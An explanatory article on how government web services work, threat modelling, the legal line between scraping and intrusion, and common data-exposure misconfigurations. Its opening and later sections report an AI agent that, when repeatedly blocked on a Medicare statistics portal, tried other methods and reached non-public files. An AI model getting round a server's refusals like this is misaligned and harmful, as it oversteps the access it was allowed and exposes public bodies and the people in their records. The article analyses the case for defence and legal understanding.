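# Weakly secured government web services and AI agents: scraping, intrusion and the threat model

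## How a government web service works, and what a threat model is

A government web service is software that a public body uses to answer requests over the internet, for example to publish statistics, take tax returns or pay benefits. In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to one such service, the portal that publishes figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was researching public spending on medicines when it was repeatedly blocked, tried other methods and reached both public and non-public files.

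The portal exists to give figures to the public, so it is hard to see at first what there was to break into, or why anyone running it should have expected an attempt. The way such a service handles a request explains what there was to break into. Whether to expect an attempt depends on what security staff call a threat model, a statement of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, what abilities and motives they have, and what routes they could use.

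### The path of a request

Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, offers its reports on a web page called *Medicare Statistics*. A visitor fills in a form there by entering the item number of a medical service, choosing a few options from drop-down menus and clicking a button. The browser turns these entries into a request, a short message containing the address of the service and the values the visitor picked. Any program can compose and send the same message without a browser. Many services also have an API (application programming interface), a separate entrance for programs that returns data instead of a page.

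On the public body's side, the request usually passes through three pieces of software, though the details vary by service. The web server receives it first. If the visitor wants a fixed file, such as a spreadsheet, the web server sends it. Otherwise, the web server passes the request to the application, the code that carries out the service's specific tasks.

The application reads the values and works out what data they call for, which can involve detailed rules. On the Medicare portal, item 65132, a blood test, became item 65175 in November 2006, so a request for the old number in the 2006–07 financial year has to return the sum of both. The application then queries the database, which holds the records, and turns the matching rows into a report. The web server sends the report to the visitor. Services Australia warns that this can take up to two minutes.

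The application queries the database under its own account and usually sends nothing that identifies the visitor. Anyone who can make the application send a query of their choosing can therefore get whatever data the application can.

The database behind a web service may hold more than the public report contains. For example, Services Australia replaces some figures on non-binary patients with an asterisk until the group passes a population threshold. If a service of this kind adds the asterisk only at the last stage, the real count is still in the database.

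### Who is asking, and what they may have

People often confuse the two checks that protect a service. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether that requester may see or change a particular item. A taxpayer who logs in with a password and a code from her phone has passed authentication. When she asks for a tax return, the application must still confirm that it is hers. If it skips that step, she can read her neighbour's return while logged in as herself.

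A user logs in once per visit, but the service has to check permission at every request for every record, and a programmer who forgets the check in just one place can expose other people's records. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks the weaknesses of web software, calls such failures broken access control and ranks them first in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one weakness in that category. The data come from security companies' tests of more than 2.8 million applications of all kinds, so the figure is not an estimate for government services. It may also be too low, because OWASP acknowledges that its data mostly cover what automated tools can test for, and an automated tool cannot easily tell which tax return belongs to which person.

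A public statistics portal doesn't require its readers to log in, so it doesn't authenticate them. It still needs authorisation, because anyone may order a report but no outsider may read the server's settings or write files to it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, quotes a notice in which OpenAI told Services Australia that the model got in "without a private account or password". The portal's readers had never needed either, so its protection depended entirely on the server refusing to do more for a stranger than it should.

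Input checks that run only in the browser do not protect the server, because the visitor controls the browser. A drop-down menu limits the visitor to the options on the list, and a script in the page may reject letters typed into a box meant for numbers. *CWE-602*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, explains that an attacker can change the values after the browser has checked them, or remove the checks altogether. The server then receives input that its designers assumed could never arrive. MITRE's remedy is to repeat every such check on the server.

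The browser's checks are still useful for telling honest users about typing errors and saving the server a little work. Input that the form would have refused is also a sign that somebody bypassed the form, but it is weak evidence of malice. A program written to collect statistics may never load the form, and a mistake in that program can produce the same forbidden input as an attack.

### What different services stand to lose

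The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds shared online services for the British government, defines a threat in *Threat Modelling* as an action that causes the disclosure, alteration or denial of something a team is trying to protect. Disclosure means that the wrong people see information, alteration means that the information is no longer correct, and denial means that people who need it cannot get it.

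For services that publish open information, such as statistics and archives, the main threats are alteration and loss of access. A false inflation figure on an official site could do harm before anyone noticed. Disclosure matters less, though withheld counts and figures awaiting release are valuable to some people. The server also needs protection. *Performing threat modelling*, guidance from the Government Security Group, which sets security policy for British departments, tells teams to consider what danger their service would pose to others if an attacker took it over. For example, an attacker might get into a benefits system through an unimportant website on the same network.

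A web service's exposure to attack also depends on how much software runs behind it. The Australian Department of Health's *Medicare statistics collection* offers Medicare figures as ready-made tables and refers readers to Services Australia for reports by item number. A web server can deliver a table as a file, without running any code on the reader's input. A report builder has to process whatever a stranger types, which gives an intruder far more to try, even if its numbers are equally harmless.

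Transactional services behind a login, such as tax and benefits, can suffer all three losses badly because they hold names, incomes and bank details, and they move money. GDS's example is GOV.UK Pay, the government's payment service. GDS expects it to attract organised criminals who can exploit faults that nobody has yet reported and get in through a supplier, so it calls for regular scanning and for penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in.

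Some internal systems can be reached from the internet by mistake, such as a caseworkers' database, an administrator's control page, or a test copy filled with real records. Their designers assumed that only colleagues on the office network would connect, so the login may be weak or absent. Everything in such a system is at risk. Its owners are also the least likely to watch for outsiders, because they do not know that outsiders can reach it.

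### Vulnerability, misconfiguration, exploit

A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend to allow. A front-door lock that any key will turn has a vulnerability. A misconfiguration is a vulnerability that comes from how people set software up, with no error in the code, as when a caretaker leaves a door with a good lock unlocked. To exploit a vulnerability is to use it, as a burglar does when he opens the faulty lock with his own key. An exploit is the means of doing so, in this case the burglar's key.

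Who can fix a weakness depends on whether it is an error in the code or a wrong setting. A supplier can correct an error in its code by issuing a new version, which each customer then has to install. A wrong setting belongs to one organisation, and a supplier's update may not correct it. OWASP found misconfiguration in 3.00% of the applications it tested and moved it from fifth place in its 2021 ranking of web application security risks to second in 2025. It attributes the rise to the growing share of software behaviour that depends on settings.

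### The parts of a threat model

No organisation can guard everything equally, so it uses a threat model to decide what to guard and how. The model starts with assets, the things worth protecting. It then describes each actor who might threaten them, including the actor's abilities and motives, the routes the actor could take to reach the assets, and what would deter the actor or reveal an attempt.

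British departments do this work in two stages. Specialists first write a threat assessment, which covers the actors. According to Government Security Group's *Sourcing a threat assessment*, it should rate each actor from very low to very high and record motivation, intent, capability and whether the threat is "malicious and intentional, or accidental and unintentional". Then, in threat modelling workshops, people who know the system draw its components and mark the trust boundaries, the points where information passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. One such boundary is between the public form and the application.

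Suppose an official had done this for a public statistics portal in about 2020. The assets would be correct figures, a working site, the withheld counts and the server with its connections to other systems. The routes would be the report form, software without the latest corrections, an administrator's login and any less secure system next door. The actors might have looked like this:

| Actor | Abilities | Motive | What deters or reveals the actor |
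|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled hacker | Ready-made tools, tried on many sites | Notoriety | Up-to-date software stops most of the tools; the traffic is conspicuous |
| State-backed group | Skill, money, patience | Political embarrassment; a way into other systems | Hard to deter; may prefer richer targets |
| Activist | Varies widely | Protest and publicity | Fear of prosecution; often announces the deed |
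| Disgruntled employee | A valid login and inside knowledge | Grievance | Loss of job, prosecution; access records |
| Journalist or researcher | Simple programs for collecting data in bulk | The figures themselves | A refusal usually suffices; heavy traffic shows in the logs |

The first two rows follow GDS, which expects state-backed groups and low-level hackers with political or reputational motives to target GOV.UK, the government's main information site. The Government Security Group's examples of possible actors include investigative journalists, activists and disgruntled employees. The remaining entries are typical of what a sensible official would have written, and few people would have disputed them at the time.

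GDS also has a way of ranking the results. A team rates the difficulty of an attack from 0 (very easy) to 5 (hard), and the reward from 0 to 5 according to how much the outcome is worth to the attacker. The score is

score = reward − difficulty,

and a higher score means a more pressing threat. Take a criminal after money, with invented but plausible ratings. Against a payment service the reward might be 5 and the difficulty 4, which gives 1. Against the statistics portal the difficulty might be only 2, but there is nothing to steal, so the reward is 0 and the score −2. On these numbers the official spends the budget on the payment service and is right to do so.

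The sum has no term for how many actors there are or how often they try, and it measures reward by what the attacker gains, which can be far less than what the public loses. A dull target's low ranking also depends partly on difficulty. If difficulty fell to 0 for everyone, the score would equal the reward, and every target with any attraction would score above zero.

Official guidance treats threat modelling as ongoing work. The Department for Education's *Threat modelling policy (Secure by Design)* requires British education officials to respond promptly to new vulnerabilities and to changes in attackers' methods. The UK Health Security Agency's *Threat modelling* standard requires a review of every system at least once a year, however small or insensitive. A statistics portal covered by either rule would have been reviewed.

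### What an AI agent adds

Automated programs have long visited public websites. A crawler, the kind of program search engines use, fetches a page, follows its links and repeats the process. A scanner sends a prepared series of test requests and compares the replies with a list of known faults. Both can be elaborate, but they follow rules that a programmer set in advance. When a site refuses a request, an ordinary crawler records the refusal and moves on to the next address, unless its programmer wrote a rule for that case.

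An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools over many steps, without a person approving each one. The tools may include a browser, a way to run code, or a scanner. The model uses the result of each step to choose the next, so it can respond to a refused request by trying another approach. The person who set the goal may not know which requests the agent will send. The Prime Minister of Australia's account follows this pattern, with blocks leading the agent to other ways of getting the same information.

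The agent on the Medicare portal fits badly into the official's table because it had a researcher's task and some of a hacker's abilities. The people in the table's last row wanted the figures but had neither the skill nor much inclination to break in for them. If the site refused them, they could write to Services Australia, which invites requests for statistics it has not put online. People with the skill to break in had little interest in the figures. The agent also fits neither of the Government Security Group's two descriptions of a threat. According to the public account, nobody had asked for an intrusion, but the steps that led to one were not a typing mistake.

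## Where reading public data ends and breaking in begins

Scraping means collecting data from a website automatically, usually by sending many requests. Intrusion means gaining access to data or functions without authorisation. A program can do either or both. The agent on the Medicare portal set out to collect figures and ended up with non-public files.

Much then depends on the word "authorised". Nobody asks permission before opening a web page, so courts and prosecutors have to infer it from other facts. There are four obvious candidates:

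- whether the owner meant the public to have the data;
- whether the requester got past a technical barrier, such as a login;
- whether the owner had forbidden the request in its terms of use;
- whether the requester knew that the data was off limits.

Stealing a password to read other people's tax returns counts as breaking in on all four questions. Disputes arise when the answers differ, usually because an owner left private data unprotected or relied on a written notice to keep people out.

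### Nova Scotia: private files at guessable addresses

In January 2017 the Canadian province of Nova Scotia opened a website for freedom-of-information requests. Anyone could use it to read documents the province had already released, and people who had requested records, often about themselves, could collect them through an account. Tully (2019), the province's privacy commissioner, explained in *Investigation Report IR19-01* that the system stored both kinds of document in one database and numbered them in the order staff uploaded them. Their web addresses differed only in that number. Staff marked each document as public or private, but the website used the mark only to choose which links to display, so a visitor who changed the number in the address received the document with that number, whether it was public or private.

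In March 2018 a 19-year-old in Halifax ran a simple program that requested every document number up to 40,000 from Nova Scotia's freedom-of-information website, a technique called enumeration. He obtained about 7,000 documents, of which some 250 contained highly sensitive personal information, Global News reported. A civil servant told the police that somebody had "hacked" the site, according to meadowlakenow's *Search warrants released in breach of Nova Scotia freedom-of-information website* (2018). Fifteen officers searched the teenager's home. In May the police dropped the case, concluding that he had not intended to commit a crime. His lawyer said he had been collecting information about a teachers' labour dispute and had not realised that the site left other files unprotected, according to rdnewsnow's *Police drop privacy-breach case against Halifax teen* (2018).

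The province plainly did not mean the public to have these files. Months later, one employee still told Tully's investigators that the downloads were theft because people had used the site in a way that nobody intended. But an outsider cannot see what the owner intended. Tully's office changed the number in the address of a page in Halifax Public Libraries' online catalogue, and the page for another item opened. She found this design common and harmless on sites where everything is public. If the owner's intention were the test, changing the number could be innocent on one site and criminal on another that looked the same.

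A second person, still unidentified when Tully reported, used the guest wifi of a theological college to open 618 documents containing personal information, apparently by changing the number by hand. The person started one Friday at a package of records meant for a single applicant, worked up to number 8575, and resumed on the Monday at 8576. Someone who opens files one at a time can see what they are, and this person kept coming back, although the server's logs don't record how much the person took in. The teenager collected about ten times as many documents and may have looked at very few. The size of a download, which first persuaded the police that the matter was serious, is therefore a poor guide to what the downloader knew.

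Tully found that the website's design was the immediate cause of the breach and that the province had broken its legal duty to make reasonable security arrangements. The province had to notify 740 applicants that others had seen their documents. A public body can therefore have a privacy breach with real victims even when nobody has committed the crime of breaking in.

### Missouri: private numbers in a public page

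In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a journalist at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source of web pages run by Missouri's education department. A page's source is the text that the server sends and the browser turns into the visible page. Most browsers let users view it. The site had exposed the numbers of more than 100,000 teachers since 2011, according to Krebs on Security (2022). The Washington Examiner's *Missouri prosecutor won’t charge reporter Parson called ‘criminal,’ ‘hacker’* (2022) reports that Renaud told the department about three of the numbers.

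Missouri officials at first proposed to thank the reporter, according to emails described in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Emails show Missouri officials ready to thank St. Louis Post-Dispatch reporter*. Governor Mike Parson instead spent months calling him a hacker and asked the state highway patrol to investigate, KCUR (2022) reported. The FBI told the state that it did not consider the incident a network intrusion, according to SC Media.

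Renaud requested the page as any visitor would, and the server included the numbers in its reply, so they were already on his computer when he saw them. He knew they were private, which is why he warned the state. A rule based on knowledge alone would therefore apply to someone who recognises a leak and reports it, but not to someone who copies the page without noticing the numbers.

For four months, one prosecutor, Locke Thompson, had discretion over whether to charge Renaud, a journalist, for reading a public web page. In February 2022 he declined to bring charges but did not clear Renaud of breaking the law. The Southeast Missourian's *Prosecutor won't charge reporter who uncovered Missouri database flaw* reported him as saying that one could argue there had been a violation, but that a misdemeanour case was not worth the public money. Ten days later, according to KCUR, he told a reporter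 that it "may have technically been a crime" without criminal intent, and suggested that legislators might revise the statute.

The Canadian case also ended because of intent, which is part of the offence there. Police arrested the teenager under a section of Canada's Criminal Code that prohibits unauthorised use of a computer with fraudulent intent. Such a law gives people who stumble on private files without a dishonest purpose a defence, whatever the server allowed them to do. But the police may have to investigate to learn what someone intended, and in Halifax that meant searching a family's home. Under a test based on the server's behaviour, they could have found an answer in the website's design and logs.

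### Gates up or down

American federal law comes closer to such a test. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The act covers practically every computer on the internet. Violations carry up to ten years in prison, and some victims can also sue.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, looked up a licence plate in a law enforcement database after an acquaintance working with the FBI offered him about $5,000. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorised access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction six to three.

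Much of the argument was about the word "so". The Act defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" covered any limit on the circumstances in which the person could obtain the information, including the department's rule about purposes. The majority held that it refers back to the use of a computer that the person may access. An employee therefore breaks this law by getting into a folder his account cannot open, but not by opening a permitted folder for a bad reason. The court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a part of it.

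The majority also reasoned that if breaking a written rule were enough, as the government argued, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy would be a criminal, and so would someone who used a false name on Facebook. The result would also depend on how each rule was worded. If one police force forbade officers to use the database for private purposes, and another forbade them to use information from it for private purposes, only the first force's officers would be committing a federal crime for the same search. This is a strong objection to using terms of use as the dividing line, because doing so would let any website owner decide what counts as a crime.

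In a footnote, the court left open whether a gate must be technical or can also be a contract or policy. The security writer Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, could not make sense of the footnote because he thought the ruling depended on that difference. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* contains an argument for counting non-technical gates: if the law gives force to passwords, it should give the same force to a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop. This argument has some merit, since such a letter reaches one known person and is hard to misunderstand, whereas few visitors read a website's terms. But the letter still lets the owner decide, one person at a time, who may read a page that everyone else can open.

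### Public pages have no gate

*hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, concerned LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in. The analytics company hiQ scraped those profiles, and LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter and invoked the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

The judges distinguished three kinds of computer system: those open to everyone, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. They reasoned that the image of an open or shut gate doesn't apply to a public website, because visiting it requires no permission. They noted that Congress had compared the law to a ban on breaking and entering, and that it at first covered only computers closed to the public. In their view, a visitor who ignores a ban from a site open to everyone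 else is probably not accessing it without authorisation.

A cease-and-desist letter can matter when the data is already behind a login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court had dealt with a company that collected data from Facebook accounts using passwords the account holders had given it. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that Facebook could withdraw the company's permission and that continuing after such a letter was unauthorised access. The hiQ judges kept that precedent but limited it to systems that generally require authorisation.

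They added, however, that a server hosting a public website may also contain areas that require authorisation, and that entering those areas without it violates the Act. A Senate committee had likewise said in 1996 that a person may be free to use a government agency's website and still be guilty of getting into its nonpublic computers. The Medicare portal has both public and restricted areas. OpenAI's statement that its model got in without a private account or password does not settle whether the model passed a barrier. The Ninth Circuit described a violation as circumventing a computer's "generally applicable rules regarding access permissions" and gave passwords as an example. A server that blocks all outsiders from reading its settings arguably has such a rule, even if it has no login page.

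The ruling is weaker than its fame suggests, because the judges were reviewing a preliminary injunction and had to decide only whether hiQ had raised a serious question. In December 2022 hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it and to stop scraping LinkedIn. The grounds, listed in the National Law Review's *LinkedIn’s Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment*, included breach of LinkedIn's user agreement and a violation of the CFAA through fake accounts that reached password-protected pages. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out that the judgment sets no precedent because the parties agreed to it. The case does show that a scraper who breaks a site's terms of use can owe money under contract law even when reading the pages was not an intrusion.

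### Scraping that overloads a site

A scraper can harm a public service without getting past any barrier. If it sends too many requests, the site may stop responding to other users, even if nobody intended that.

The total number of requests is a poor measure of harm, which also depends on how fast they arrive and how much work each one requires. In one 2026 case, AI agents sent about 200,000 requests to a US Education Department site. That many requests would average just over two a second if spread over a day, but more than 300 a second if sent within ten minutes. Even a modest number of simultaneous requests for reports as slow as the Medicare portal's could keep other users waiting.

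Many websites try to manage automated visitors with robots.txt, a plain text file at a standard address that lists the parts of the site automated programs should stay out of. The owner can set different rules for different programs. A well-behaved crawler reads the file first and skips the parts it is asked to avoid, but the server does not enforce the file. It answers requests for the listed addresses as it would if the file did not exist. The file is therefore only a request and does not protect private data. It can even draw attention to such data by publishing its address.

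A server can enforce a limit on how fast anyone may send requests, which stops even a program that ignores notices. Some scrapers get around the limit by spreading their requests over many network addresses, so that each address appears to be a separate visitor. Under the reasoning in *hiQ*, a scraper that does this and obtains only public pages has probably not broken in. It has evaded a control on how the server is used, and the owner's complaint is about the load on the server.

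American law has an old civil claim for that complaint, trespass to chattels, or interfering with someone else's movable property. The Ninth Circuit noted in *hiQ* that it may be available against scrapers, at least when they cause demonstrable harm. Courts have disagreed about how much harm is necessary. In 2000 a court found that eBay would probably win against a company that scraped its auctions, even without physical harm to eBay's servers. In 2003 another court held that crawling Ticketmaster's public pages was not enough by itself, and the California Supreme Court required actual or threatened injury in a case about Intel's computers. An archive that wants to sue therefore has a much stronger case if it has measured the slowdown. In the meantime it can use technical measures against harmful bots, which the *hiQ* judges left site owners free to do.

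### The line that survives the cases

Setting the disputes side by side shows how the four candidates perform.

| Case | Data meant for the public? | Barrier passed? | Forbidden in writing? | Requester knew it was off limits? | Result under computer-crime law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax teenager | Not all of it | No | Not at issue | Apparently not | No charge |
| Missouri journalist | No | No | Not at issue | Knew the numbers were private | No charge |
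| Van Buren | No | No, his login covered it | Yes | Knew the rule | Conviction overturned |
| hiQ, public profiles | Yes | No | Yes | Knew of LinkedIn's objection | Probably no violation |
| hiQ, fake accounts | No | Yes | Yes | Presumably | Agreed judgment against hiQ |
| Power Ventures | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the letter | Violation |

The technical barrier is the only factor that separates the last two rows from the rest. Written prohibitions and guilty knowledge appear in both groups, and three of the four cases that ended without liability for computer crime involved private data. The barrier is also the only factor that both the requester and the owner can observe at the time, because the requester encounters it and the owner can check that it works.

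Five well-known disputes are a small sample, and two of them leave open whether an unadvertised number in a web address could count as a barrier. The authorities in Halifax and Missouri relied on the absence of criminal intent, so no court decided the question. Under the reasoning in *hiQ*, such a number probably could not count as a barrier, because the website hid the links but did nothing to stop the requests.

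A harder case is a taxpayer who logs in to her own account and opens her neighbour's return because the application didn't check whose it was. Her login was legitimate, and no further barrier stopped her. Yet the U.S. Supreme Court has referred to areas of a computer that are "off limits", and anyone would recognise a neighbour's tax return as one. Whether she broke in depends partly on what she knew, especially if she goes on to open more returns.

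A barrier also does not have to be strong to count. Someone who exploits a vulnerability to make a server do something it normally blocks has still bypassed a barrier. The Nova Scotia server had no rule against the ordinary requests it received, and it answered them as programmed. Many real faults fall between these two cases, and for those a court would have to look closely at what the requester sent.

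### When a program makes the decision

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dealt with an AI agent for the first time, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which includes an agent that can shop for its user. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the agent entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in violation of Amazon's terms. In March a lower court had granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity, regardless of what its customers had allowed.

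The appeals court set the injunction aside. The judges reasoned that the CFAA applies to persons and the Assistant is a tool, so the person accessing Amazon was the user (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They relied on how the agent worked. It took screenshots in the user's browser, sent them to Perplexity's servers and received instructions on how to navigate, so it could not operate "wholly independently" (opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*). The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as technically correct.

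The judges confined the ruling to these facts. As ZwillGen notes, they did not decide whether the access was authorised, and they did not rule out that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing a site. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine more closely what a provider does to help its users, with no clear point at which the provider becomes responsible.

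The reasoning suits an agent that buys what its user told it to buy, but it is awkward for one that is asked for a statistic and finds its own way around a refusal. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the Act still requires that the access be intentional, and this user intended only to get a figure. An agent could then get past a real barrier without anyone having committed the federal offence. On the Medicare portal, OpenAI was running the agent itself, so there was also no shopper between the company and the website. The barrier test can determine whether the act was an intrusion without determining who should be held responsible for it.

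Knowledge is a harder standard to apply to a program than to a person. The Canadian police could ask what the teenager had meant to do, and the Missouri prosecutor could ask Renaud the same. With an agent, the instruction may be innocent and the decisive step may come much later, in a choice that no person saw. The reason for a refusal may also be unclear, because a server may send the same short message whether it has received too many requests, its owner does not want bots, or the file is private. Retrying more slowly is reasonable if there were too many requests, but if the file is private, retrying while also looking for a way around the refusal is an attempt at intrusion.

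A congressional committee once proposed a test that depends less on inferring what someone was thinking. In a passage about a related law on electronic communications, which the Ninth Circuit quoted in *hiQ*, the committee said a person could reasonably treat a communication as public if its means of access were widely known and the person met no "warnings, encryptions, password requests, or other indicia of intended privacy". Investigators could apply much the same test to an agent if its operator had kept a record of each reply it received and each request it sent next. They would still have to decide how clear a warning must be before a program should stop, which neither *hiQ* nor *Amazon v. Perplexity* settles.

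## The configuration errors that expose public databases

Nova Scotia's website gave out private documents because it didn't check whether visitors were allowed to see them. A missing access check on individual records is one of five types of weakness that recur when governments expose data. The others are data left open by default, injection, unpatched software components, and reporting tools that hold more data than they display.

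Only data left open and reporting tools that contain too much data come mainly from settings, although people often call all of these problems configuration errors. Missing checks and injection flaws are errors in the service's own code, and outdated components are maintenance failures.

### Missing checks on individual records

Suppose a benefits portal numbers its claims from 1 to 1,000,000. When a claimant opens her claim, the address of the page contains the record number. For each request, the application checks that the user is logged in before fetching the record, but it never checks that the record belongs to that user. Any claimant can therefore read anyone else's claim by changing the number in the address, and a program making one request a second could collect all of them in under twelve days.

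Security specialists call this fault an insecure direct object reference. In July 2023, the American cyber security agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warned about it in a joint advisory, *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*. According to the advisory, the omission that lets a user read a neighbour's record can also let them see data reserved for staff, use a function meant for administrators, or change and delete records. On the benefits portal, a stranger who could change a claimant's bank details would do more harm than one who could only read them.

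Random record numbers make guessing hopeless. A common kind, the UUID (universally unique identifier), is 128 binary digits long. In the random version six of the digits have fixed values, which leaves 2^122, or about 5.3 × 10^36, possible numbers. If the portal scatters its million records among them, the chance that a single guess finds a record is

10^6 ÷ (5.3 × 10^36) ≈ 2 × 10^−31,

or 2 in 10^31. At a billion guesses a second, far more than any web server could answer, the first hit would take about 170 trillion years on average. Nearly every guess would also produce an error, and staff can set the server to raise an alarm when errors pile up. Someone counting through consecutive numbers gets a stream of successful replies, which look like ordinary use.

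A long random number doesn't replace an ownership check, because people can obtain the number without guessing it. The claimant may leave the address in the browser history of a library computer or forward it to an adviser. The portal's logs contain it, and another page may list it by mistake. Without an ownership check, any logged-in user who has the address can open the claim. CISA recommends random identifiers but adds that UUIDs should not be used as security capabilities, meaning tokens that give access to whoever holds them. Some kinds of UUID are also easier to predict, because software builds them from the time and the computer's network address.

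The fix is to look up each record by both its number and its owner. If the claim belongs to someone else, the search finds nothing, even if the numbers run consecutively and the user has the right address. Real access rules are more complicated because a caseworker, a parent or someone with power of attorney may also be entitled to see a claim. According to CISA, the fault is hard to prevent outside the development process because every use is different and no simple library can supply the check. The advisory recommends that applications deny access by default, so that a page reveals nothing if its programmer forgot to write an access rule. Testers can log in as one invented claimant and confirm that they cannot open another's record.

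In a case that became public in July 2026, the Vatican prayer app Click to Pray exposed the names and email addresses of more than 700,000 account holders through an API that anyone could read with a browser, according to SC Media's *Vatican's 'Click to Pray' app leaks personal data of hundreds of thousands* (2026). The app belongs to a church network rather than a government, but a benefits office could make the same mistake with far more sensitive data.

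An authorisation failure at the Texas Department of Insurance exposed part of an application that manages workers' compensation claims. Members of the public could access this protected area from March 2019 to January 2022, according to The Texas Tribune's *Personal information of 1.8 million Texans with Department of Insurance claims* (2022). The information included names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and descriptions of injuries. The department's *Notice of data security event* attributes the exposure to programming code that "allowed internet access to a protected area of the application", but does not specify whether the code skipped a check on each record or failed to restrict the whole area.

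The department learned of the fault on 4 January 2022, took the application offline and corrected the code. State auditors recorded the exposure in a report that May but kept their specific findings out of the public version for security reasons, according to *Texas Department of Insurance leak went undetected for three years* (2022). The figure of 1.8 million, from the department's notice to the state's attorney general, counts people the leak may have affected, which can be far more than the number whose records someone read. A forensics company searched the web for signs of misuse and found none.

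### Data left open by default

A default is the setting a product has before anyone changes it. Some products make data public by default, so an owner who overlooks one setting can publish a database without deciding to.

Microsoft's Power Apps, a set of tools for building websites and forms with little programming, worked this way until 2021. Public bodies used it during the pandemic for jobs such as vaccination appointments. Each website, or portal, kept its data in tables and displayed selected rows in lists. The owner could also turn on a feed that passed a list's contents to other programs. The tables had permissions that shut out anonymous visitors, but these didn't apply to a list until the owner switched on a separate option, which was off by default. An owner who turned on the feed but missed this option made the whole list public.

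The security company UpGuard noticed one such portal in May 2021 and went looking for others. In UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) the company describes notifying 47 organisations, whose portals exposed 38 million records between them. Several were American public bodies:

| Public body | What the open lists contained | Records in the largest list |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana Department of Health | Covid-19 cases and contacts, with dates of birth and home addresses | 747,980 |
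| Denton County, Texas | Vaccination appointments, with names and dates of birth | 632,171 |
| New York City Department of Education | Names and student accounts | 412,220 |
| Maryland Department of Health | What appeared to be Covid-19 testing appointments | 280,410 |
| New York's transport authority, the MTA | Employees' dates of birth, union membership and vaccinations | 78,865 |

The 38 million figure is a count of records, and one person can appear in several. Indiana's two main lists had a total of 1,087,240 entries for 749,618 people.

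UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June. Five days later Microsoft closed the case because it considered the behaviour "by design". Microsoft had a reasonable argument, since the product worked as documented and the documentation warned owners to turn the permissions on. Some lists, such as vaccination site locations, were also supposed to be public. UpGuard agreed that the feature was not strictly a software vulnerability but argued that Microsoft should treat it as one, because only a change to the product would stop customers repeating the mistake.

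The evidence favours UpGuard. Several governments told the company that they had reviewed the security of their portals without spotting the problem. Microsoft, which makes the product, had made the same mistake on a payroll portal with 332,000 contact records for its own workforce, so carelessness by each customer is a poor explanation. The research doesn't give an error rate because UpGuard did not count the portals whose owners had set them up correctly.

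Microsoft later turned the permissions on by default for new portals and released a tool to help owners check existing ones. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Power Pages Data Exposure Reviewed*, it now treats the old feeds as deprecated, and site owners must explicitly enable each API on Power Pages, the successor product. Closed defaults protect owners who leave the settings alone, but not those who deliberately open a list and later add private data to it. Public bodies therefore also need an inventory of what they have put online and regular checks of what an anonymous visitor can access.

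Indiana's response shows how a misconfiguration can lead to an accusation of hacking. The state's health department signed a declaration with UpGuard certifying that the data had been publicly exposed and stating how many people it concerned. Six days later, the state said in a press release that UpGuard had "improperly accessed" the data. UpGuard replied that the state's settings had authorised anonymous users. UpGuard was right if the test is whether a requester got past a barrier, because the portal had no rule against its requests. The state confirmed from logs it obtained from Microsoft that nobody else had accessed the data.

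A company that serves many governments can also leave storage open. In October 2026 a researcher found an exposed database tied to CitySourced, a platform that American local governments use to communicate with residents. *Over 42 million records exposed by local government technology platform* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that it contained more than 42 million records. According to *Massive GovTech breach leaks 42 million documents* (Fadilpašić, 2026), anyone with a browser could open it, and thousands of the documents were full of personal information. Thousands is a small share of 42 million, so the total is a poor measure of how many people the exposure could hurt. A council that relies on such a platform may have no access to the storage settings, and can then protect its residents only by limiting what it sends and requiring the supplier to check the settings.

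### Injection

Injection is a class of vulnerability in which a system treats a user's input as an instruction. The best-known kind involves SQL, the language many applications use to query their databases. A badly written application builds each query by pasting the user's input into a line of SQL, so the database can't distinguish the programmer's code from the input. If the input contains SQL, it can change the query, and the user may then get anything the application's account can read.

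Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The application sends the database a fixed command with gaps and supplies the visitor's entries separately. The database then treats each entry purely as a value, whatever characters it contains. The method is old and reliable, but a single query written without it is enough to leave the application vulnerable. Administrators can limit the damage by giving each application an account that can access only the tables it needs.

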